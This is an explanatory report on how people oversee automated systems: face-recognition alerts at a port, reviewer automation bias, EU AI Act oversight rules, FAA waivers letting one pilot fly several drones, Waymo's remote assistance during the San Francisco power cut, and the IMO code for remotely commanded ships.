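Operator approval suits some of the seven better than others. A camera turns too often for the operator to approve every movement, so the port would have to mark private areas on the map in advance and have the software black them out. Following a person is slower and more serious, so the operator can reasonably approve each case.

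In face recognition, the operator approves a search rather than the scan of each face. By the time the software finds a match, it has already scanned everyone else in the picture. Number plate matches are easier to check than face matches, because the operator can usually read the plate in the picture and compare it with the list of wanted plates.

The last row reverses the usual arrangement, in which a system keeps recordings until someone deletes them. If the port deletes recordings by default, someone has to give a reason for keeping a clip. The port must still keep recordings long enough for people to report a theft or complain about a flight.

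### Nineteen alerts from 10,000 faces

Suppose 10,000 people pass through the terminal in a day, and 10 of them are on a list of people barred from the port. The software recognises 90 per cent of those on the list and wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 9,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10

The software correctly raises no alert for 99.9 per cent of the unlisted passengers, yet slightly more than half of its alerts are wrong. It also misses one person on the list, so no reviewer checks that person. On a day when only one listed person came, about one alert in twelve would be right.

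A false-match rate of about 0.1 per cent per passenger is still realistic with modern software if the port's list has 1,000 names. In tests on pictures like those governments use, modern systems can keep the rate for each comparison between two faces below 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million, while missing fewer than 1 per cent of true matches, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026). But the software compares every passenger with all 1,000 names, which makes a false match about 1,000 times more likely than in a single comparison.

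Cutting the list to 10 names would reduce false alerts to about one every ten days. But a drone's pictures may be dark, blurred or taken from above, so the port should expect more errors than in those tests.

### What the reviewer needs

The reviewer has to separate the nine true alerts from the ten false ones. They need to see the drone's sharpest frames beside the dated reference photograph, with enough time to study both. They should know that about half of all alerts are wrong, and they need a "can't tell" button so they don't have to choose yes or no when unsure. The reason the person is on the list matters for choosing a response, but it could influence the comparison, so the screen should show it only after the reviewer's first answer.

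A high similarity score isn't enough to confirm a match, because every alert has a score above the threshold. An independent check is more useful, such as having staff look at the passenger's ticket without treating the passenger as a suspect.

The screen should also show only a few possible matches. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes an experiment in which Australian government face examiners searched lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates. With longer lists, they raised more false alarms and found fewer true matches. In the case that led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest, a Michigan State Police search returned 243 pictures, and the examiner chose the one ranked ninth.

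Defenders of police face recognition point to this human step. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand how police are meant to use the technology. In its account, the technology supports an investigation in which an expert compares the faces in detail. That describes the intended procedure fairly, but an examiner also reviewed the pictures in the Williams case, so the protection depends on how well examiners compare the faces.

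### How well people check a match

The average person gets 10 to 30 per cent of comparisons between unfamiliar faces wrong, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. Some people are almost perfect and others barely do better than chance, so the port should test its reviewers before relying on them.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether an earlier verdict sways people who are comparing faces. They showed 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces, and later excluded 33 who failed a simple check with celebrity faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or another human. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest.

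| Label on the pair | Took two people for one | Recognised the same person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

The labels changed how much similarity people required before they answered "same", but didn't make them measurably worse at telling faces apart. A label from a human had the same effect as one from a computer, although more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify someone.

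At the port, every alert in effect labels a pair "same person", because the reviewer knows that the software shows only pairs it has matched. The port could mix in pairs that the software had rejected, so that the reviewer could no longer assume every pair on the screen was a match. Like planted errors, these extra pairs would take up the reviewer's time.

Edakoth and colleagues left out the labels and used false matches from four commercial systems. Their 801 untrained reviewers accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches that occur only at a loose setting, but 21 per cent of those that also occur at a much stricter one. A stricter setting removes the weaker lookalikes, so the reviewer sees only the most similar faces.

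The stricter setting still leads to fewer wrongly confirmed matches, so this is no reason for the port to choose a looser one. Tightening the false-match rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 removes 99 per cent of false matches. Even if reviewers then accept 21 per cent of the remainder instead of 8.5 per cent, wrongly confirmed matches fall about fortyfold. The risk is that managers see reviewers do well at a loose setting and assume they will do as well at a strict one. Reviewers' error rates also differed almost twofold between the four systems at the strict setting, although the systems were about equally accurate. A port should therefore test the software together with the people who will check its matches.

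Deciding before seeing the machine's answer can reduce over-reliance but does not eliminate it. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an experiment in which 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, but the system alone scored 92.3 per cent. When the system was wrong, many participants dropped a correct answer to agree with it. People who had been guessing did so in 33 per cent of these cases, and people who had felt certain did so in 6.7 per cent.

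There were only six such errors per person, and participants, unlike a reviewer at the port, couldn't look at the faces again once the verdict appeared. Still, the software should save the reviewer's first answer and send any disagreement to someone else, instead of letting the reviewer quietly change their mind.

Making the machine's errors obvious may not be enough either. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, had their system fail only on pairs of faces that more than 89 per cent of people judge correctly. Participants still often failed to correct these errors, and they overruled many of the system's correct answers.

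The rates from Edakoth and colleagues' strict setting give a rough idea of what would happen to the port's 19 alerts. In their study, reviewers recognised 67 per cent of true matches. The last row of the table is for two reviewers who must both say yes, assuming their mistakes are independent.

| Review | True matches confirmed | False matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 10 |
| One reviewer | 6 | 2 |
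| Two reviewers | 4 | 0.4 |

One reviewer removes most of the false alerts and a second removes most of the rest, but together they also reject more than half of the true matches. Results in real use could be better, because the test pairs were chosen to be difficult and the reviewers were untrained. They could also be worse, because the test pictures were sharp and well lit, and two reviewers may well mistake the same lookalike for a match.

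### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats live face recognition by police differently from other uses, banning it in public places except in a few situations. In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police installing mobile cameras in a shopping mall to identify wanted people. Police drones doing the same over the terminal would presumably fall under the ban.

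The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists three exceptions: searching for missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must first allow the exception in its own law. The most important approval then comes from outside the control room, from a court or independent authority that must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start first and apply within 24 hours.

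This ban doesn't cover a port authority that scans faces for its own purposes. Its system counts as "high-risk", which brings legal duties, and data protection law may still forbid the scan.

One of those duties is human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The supplier of a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness by itself is a weak safeguard. Hua and colleagues told participants exactly how often a system was right, and participants still followed many of its errors.

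Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces from a drone. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. At the port, they would have to do this before a patrol set out because of a face match. The rule wouldn't apply to an alert about a boat or a number plate, because neither is biometric.

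The word "separately" allows a weak form of checking. According to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system's operator may be one of the two people who check, and an automatic log entry for each check can be enough. A port could therefore meet the standard by having two people each click quickly to confirm.

The two-person rule also doesn't apply to police, migration, border control or asylum work if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A port guard might therefore need a colleague's confirmation before asking a passenger to leave, even though a police officer might not need it before making an arrest.

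Police still face other limits under the European Commission's *Article 26*. To search recordings for a suspect's face, they generally need authorisation from a court or a suitable authority within 48 hours. They don't need it for the first identification of a possible suspect if objective facts link that person to the crime. Each search must be linked to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based on the system's output alone. They must record each use of the system and report on its use every year.

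Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on this group of high-risk systems, including the duties in Articles 14 and 26. It cites unfinished technical standards as one reason for the delay. The ban on live police use has applied since February 2025, and the rules for enforcing it start on 2 August 2026, according to a European Commission report.

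Systems already in use by then must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. Other existing systems must comply only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A private port that installs a face recognition system in early 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might therefore never have to follow the two-person rule.

### Police drones

American police departments already use drones much as the port does. *The BVLOS revolution continues*, an article sponsored by the drone maker Skydio, describes flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. Las Vegas police received permission in September 2025 for one pilot to oversee four drones, and 12 more agencies, including New York's police, have since received the same permission.

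In Skydio's examples, a pilot starts every flight. The pilot can send a drone to an emergency call, send a second to relieve it when its battery runs low, or start up to four pre-programmed patrols. Software then handles much of the flying. As at the port, a person is in the loop for the launch, but a pilot who starts a patrol is approving a period of watching before anything has happened, rather than responding to a particular event as in an emergency.

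According to Skydio, the aviation regulator's main concern is whether one pilot can safely supervise several aircraft. A police department could satisfy the regulator without deciding whom its drones' cameras may follow or how long to keep the video.

The case for these programmes is strongest in emergencies. A drone doesn't have to wait for an officer to drive across town, and it can watch a scene continuously. It might also show officers that a reported gun is an umbrella before they confront anyone. These benefits are plausible, but Skydio's article doesn't give response times or compare outcomes of calls with and without drones.

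The main objection to saving on staff is that staffing, which Skydio calls the biggest obstacle to larger programmes, has also limited how much police can film. If one pilot can run four patrols, a department can record far more of a city without asking the council for more officers. A drone flying to a genuine emergency can also film every garden it passes.

Two American court rulings concern what happens to aerial recordings. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that Baltimore's police needed a warrant to use images from crewed planes that had filmed most of the city by day. People appeared only as dots, but the police kept the images for 45 days and could use them to reconstruct people's movements. In 2023 a California appeals court ruled that police in Chula Vista, an early user of drones for emergency calls, couldn't treat all of their drone video as exempt from public-records law.

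The Baltimore ruling suggests that approving each flight is too narrow a form of control, because individually harmless recordings can together reveal where someone goes. The Chula Vista ruling lets outsiders check at least some of what the police filmed.

A written policy can't show whether police follow it. An auditor could compare each flight with the emergency call that supposedly prompted it, check where the camera pointed on the way, and look for recordings kept past their deletion date. The auditor should also count how many alerts led to a stop and how many of those stops involved the wrong person. These checks require a log of the camera's direction and every later search of the video, as well as the pilot's commands.

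### When a picture leads to force

A surveillance drone can contribute to an injury or death without carrying a weapon. Suppose one reviewer confirms a face match at the terminal, and the port asks armed police to find the passenger. With one reviewer, about two of the eight confirmed matches in the earlier table would be wrong. If the police know this error rate, they may approach the passenger with a question, but if they receive only "confirmed match, possibly dangerous", they may arrive with their guns drawn.

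Howard and colleagues' results suggest that the word "confirmed" would sway the officers even though it came from a person, not a machine. The message should therefore include both pictures, the time of the sighting and any disagreement between the reviewers. It should also separate what the camera recorded from what the list contains. "Possibly dangerous" may come from an old entry about the person on the list, who may not be the person in the terminal.

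In war, a scout drone's software might mark a vehicle, and the operator of an armed drone might then approve an attack on it. The Department of Defense directive covers the armed drone. It requires weapon systems to have data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit, which could include the scout's pictures once the weapon system uses them. It's harder to see how the directive could cover the scout's earlier choices, such as which road to watch or which vehicles to leave unmarked. These choices affect which targets the operator considers and whether the operator can see a school bus near one of them.

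An approval for surveillance should therefore never count as an approval for force. The reviewer at the port agreed that two faces looked alike, and someone else agreed to send a patrol, but neither judged whether the passenger was a threat. The officers at the terminal have to judge that from what the passenger is doing when they arrive.

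## How do civil fleets divide control between people and software?

In the United States, the port's night shift would be illegal without special permission, because one operator flies four drones at once. To get permission, the port would have to explain how one person would handle problems with several drones at the same time, but it would not have to promise that a person approves every movement. Companies that run driverless taxis and crewless ships have to explain the same thing, but their vehicles can't all stop safely in the same way.

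| Fleet | Who acts first | What the person may decide | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and police drones | The pilot starts the flight | Whether to pause, recall or fly a drone by hand | The drone carries on along its planned route |
| Driverless taxis | The car drives, and asks when it is unsure | What advice to give the car | The car may wait where it is, even in a traffic lane |
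| Remotely operated cargo ships | Either the crew ashore or the software, depending on the ship | Anything a captain on board could decide, as far as the link allows | The ship falls back on whatever its designers planned |

### One pilot per drone, with exceptions

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a pilot fly only one small commercial drone at a time under its Part 107 rules. The FAA may waive this limit for work such as light shows, farm surveys and mapping if automation and monitoring keep the risk down. Part 107 also requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight, so an operator in a control room needs a waiver from that rule too.

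Until recently, waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight allowed only one drone per pilot, according to the trade news site DroneXL (2026). The Las Vegas police waiver of September 2025 allowed four. According to the summary by the drones' maker, Skydio's *Part 107 Certificate of Waiver*, the drones must generally stay below 200 feet (about 60 metres) and within three miles of base, and may fly over people only if they carry a parachute.

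The New York Power Authority, a state-owned electricity company, received a similar waiver in early 2026. Its drones inspect power lines and dams along preset routes, and the software calls in staff only when they need to step in. This is management by exception, with the pilot in the loop for the launch and on the loop afterwards. The company's *NYPA Receives FAA Waiver Allowing Expanded Drone Operations* (2026) adds that it was still writing its operating procedures in March and planned to have an outside group test four of its drone systems. Getting the waiver first isn't necessarily careless, since the company is introducing the system over several years, but the waiver isn't evidence that its pilots already manage four drones in daily work.

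### From four drones to twenty

The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026) for Duquesne Light, an electricity company in Pittsburgh, lets one pilot fly four drones. Each drone must follow a planned route inside a geofence, though the pilot may fly by hand when something abnormal happens. The screen must show each drone's position, height, speed, battery and signal strength. It must also alert the pilot if a drone leaves the geofence, loses its link or performs badly, or if another aircraft comes near. The waiver forbids night flights, so it wouldn't cover the port's patrol.

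Other companies have permission to fly more than four. A *Certificate of Waiver* (2026) from the FAA allows Enhanced Patrol, a company in Tennessee, to fly six drones per pilot. In July the FAA allowed Skydio itself to fly twenty, in a *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026).

| Holder | Drones per pilot | How the pilot controls them |
|---|---|---|
| Duquesne Light, from April 2026 | 4 | Each drone has its own control and radio system, and the pilot has a labelled controller for each within easy reach |
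| Enhanced Patrol, from January 2026 | 6 | One combined system controls all the drones and has backup flight controls and radio links |
| Skydio, from July 2026 | 20 | One specified fleet management system monitors the position and condition of every drone |

Under both of the larger permits, a fault in one system must not endanger the other drones. Each drone also needs an independent system that can bring it down safely inside the permitted area if the control link fails. In these three cases, the pilot may fly more drones when software does more of the monitoring and a single fault can do less damage. The certificates don't give a formula, so it is unclear how the FAA arrived at six or twenty drones.

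Enhanced Patrol's pilot must share the control room with an "electronic observer", who can watch the equipment that detects other aircraft. If each pilot has one observer, "six drones per pilot" means two people for six drones.

Skydio's permission for twenty drones limits each one to six pounds (2.7 kilograms) and requires routes that stay within a site or right of way and avoid people. The drones may briefly cross over uninvolved people, but may not hover above them or follow them. Under these terms, the port's operator could supervise many preset fence patrols, but could not leave a drone hovering over the family on the yacht.

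Skydio's software also has fleet commands that let a pilot, with one click, make every drone pause, return to land, or descend because a low-flying aircraft is near. Stopping the fleet takes one decision, whether it has four drones or twenty. The pilot still has to handle the drones one by one if they need different responses, for instance if one has a failing motor and another is heading for a crane.

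### The delayed rule for routine flights

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, because it wants to stop handling these flights one waiver at a time. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the proposal covers uses including package delivery, farming, inspection and public safety. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes Part 108 as a separate route for more complex flights, alongside Part 107.

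President Trump had ordered the FAA to finish the rule by 1 February 2026, but the agency missed the deadline. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over whether drones or crewed aircraft should give way when they meet at low altitude. The FAA reopened the proposal for public comment at the end of January, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule* (2026). On 10 July it sent a final version, which was not yet public, to the White House office that reviews federal rules. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) describes this as one of the last stages before publication.

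The dispute over right of way also affects how many drones one person can supervise. If a drone must always give way, the pilot or the software might have to react quickly whenever a helicopter approaches the fleet. Requiring the helicopter to give way in some cases leaves the drone pilot with less to do, but the helicopter crew then has to spot a small drone in time to avoid it.

### Cars that ask for advice

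Remote staff at Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, advise the cars' software, which is a different job from a drone pilot's. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. When the software is uncertain about something, it sends them a question, then decides whether to use the answer.

About 70 of these people were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. That is more than twice as many vehicles as Skydio's permit allows each drone pilot. But drone pilots are responsible for all of their aircraft in flight, while Waymo's staff deal only with cars that request help. Some of the 3,000 cars will also have been parked or charging. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, so even if the staff spent all their time on requests, they would have less than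 two minutes per ride on average.

This arrangement has the same weakness as the port's list of boats. If a car misjudges a situation and does not detect the error, it will not request help, so the remote staff will have no chance to correct it.

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether 70 people are enough, because that depends on how often the cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven driverless vehicle companies, found that all of them refused to disclose this. Several did disclose the delay on the connection between car and staff. Waymo's is typically 150 milliseconds each way for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. These delays matter a great deal when someone steers a car remotely, but less when the car is stopped and waiting for advice. The wait for a free staff member could be hundreds of times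 longer than the connection delay.

The companies also told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report casts doubt on this with a case from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a car's ability to reject advice doesn't always prevent an error.

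"Remote assistance" can also include some driving. Tesla told Markey's office that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Some of Waymo's American staff can move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, although Waymo said in February that they had done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

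### When the traffic lights failed in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but sometimes a car sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike". A backlog built up, some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

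The local transport authority, SFCTA, reported after a public hearing in March 2026 that more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

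If 1,500 cars had sent a question at the same moment, and 70 people had needed 30 seconds for each answer, the last car would have waited almost 11 minutes. It might then have had to send another question at the next dark junction. These figures are illustrative, since neither account gives the number of staff on duty that day or their response times, but they show how a team that is large enough on an ordinary day can fall far behind. The queue calculation for the port's drones assumed that proposals arrive independently, whereas in San Francisco one fire prompted many questions at once.

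Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. Such cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. Koopman called the event an "operational management failure". That seems right for an individual car, because stopping at a dark junction is cautious, but a thousand cars that all stop can still block a city.

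The order of the answers may matter as well as their speed. Stanford CIS points out that some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. If they answer requests in order of arrival, they may tell a car to go while another Waymo is blocking it. Waymo said at the hearing that it was introducing a way to prioritise problems.

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce how often its cars request confirmation. It now sends them information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". It describes the confirmation requests as a precaution from its early days that no longer suits the size of the fleet. In the terms used for the port, Waymo is relaxing an approval gate because the staff answering the requests couldn't keep up.

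Whether this makes the streets safer depends on what mistakes the staff were catching. The check wasn't worth keeping if they told nearly every car to go ahead, but the cars have lost some protection if staff sometimes stopped one from driving into a cyclist's path. In its account, Waymo doesn't report how often staff told a car not to go ahead.

Missy Cummings, who helped develop the fan-out formula that includes waiting time, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the case shows the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff. A regulator could, for example, require enough staff for a foreseeable emergency. At the hearing, Waymo declined to tell the city its ratio of remote staff to cars, how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would be able to respond faster.

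### A captain ashore

Maritime law has traditionally put one person, the master, in command of the ship from its bridge. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships that still requires a master but no longer requires them to be on board. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports that the master retains overall responsibility at all times, wherever they are. They may work from a remote operations centre, a control room ashore with a data link to the ship.

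Unlike a Waymo worker, who gives advice that the car may reject and then moves on to the next question, a master remains responsible for the whole voyage, including the parts in which software steers. According to gCaptain, naming somebody as master on paper isn't enough. This condition is sensible because a master ashore who can't see what the ship is doing or change its course would mainly be there to take the blame.

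The IMO's safety code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*). It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, a measure of a ship's internal volume (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). The IMO plans to begin a period of gathering experience in late 2026. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) says the code could become mandatory as early as 2028, which would leave little time to learn from real voyages.

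The MASS Code keeps the role of master but does not determine civil or criminal liability after an accident, as Leite Neves da Luz notes in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. Outside assessments of the code are provisional. Friedman (2026) based *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* on an advance draft in June because the final text was not yet public.

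A ship is also the hardest of these vehicles to bring to a safe stop. It can't pull over, and drifting is dangerous in a busy channel. Anchoring works only where the water is shallow enough. The right response to a lost link also changes during a voyage. In open sea it may be safest to slow down and hold course, while near a harbour the ship may need a tug or a crew on board.

The code reflects this by treating the ship, the operations centre, the data link and the people as one system, according to the ship classification company DNV. DNV says each design still needs its own documented case for approval. If one centre looked after several ships, that case should cover a storm that hits all of them at once, because the staff ashore could then face the same rush as Waymo's did.

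### What counts as proof that one person can cope

In all of these fleets, software handles the ordinary motion and people deal with exceptions. Whether a person can cope therefore depends more on how many vehicles could need help in the same minute, and how long each can safely wait, than on how many vehicles that person oversees.

The FAA asks some of the right questions. The FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Safety Explanation Guidelines and Guiding Questions* (2023) requires anyone who wants to fly several drones at once to explain:

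- how the pilot will stop all the drones if there is a hazard
- how the pilot will know that one drone has failed, and what they will do
- how the pilot will respond if several drones fail at the same time
- what the drones will do if communications fail.

Waymo faced the third of these questions during the power cut. But the list leaves out how many decisions the pilot will have to make in an hour and how long each will take.

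Applicants for a waiver submit mostly written evidence. According to the FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Section Specific Evaluation Information*, evaluators study a description of the planned flights, an analysis of the risks, and the reasoning and data behind each safeguard. The certificates then require documented training that covers abnormal situations and includes a demonstration of flying skills. They don't require a test in which one pilot deals with four or twenty drones in trouble at once. Some applicants may have run such tests, since the certificates leave many details to the applications.

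For police and other public safety agencies, the FAA judges each system separately and typically allows about four drones per pilot, according to Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*. Skydio argues that its software keeps the pilot's workload manageable. This is reasonable, since a drone that flies home by itself when its battery runs low saves the pilot a decision, but it doesn't show how well the pilot performs. In the FleetScape study, pilots knew much less about the state of each drone with 10 in the air than with 5, which is a good reason to test real pilots before giving them 20 drones.

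Driverless car companies have to prove even less. Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance, so each company decides how many staff it needs and how long a car may wait for help. A regulator could start by requiring companies to report how often their cars ask for help, how long the slowest answers take, and how both figures change in an emergency.

The port could run a more direct test on a simulator at three in the morning. Within one minute, the supplier would cut the link to drone 1, close the airspace over berth 4 while drone 3 is on its way there, and raise two boat alerts. The port would record how long it takes until every drone is safe and which alert the operator missed. It should then repeat the test with nobody at the console. If drone 3 flies into the closed airspace only in the second run, the port's safety depends on the operator reacting in time, and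 it should not add more drones until it fixes that.
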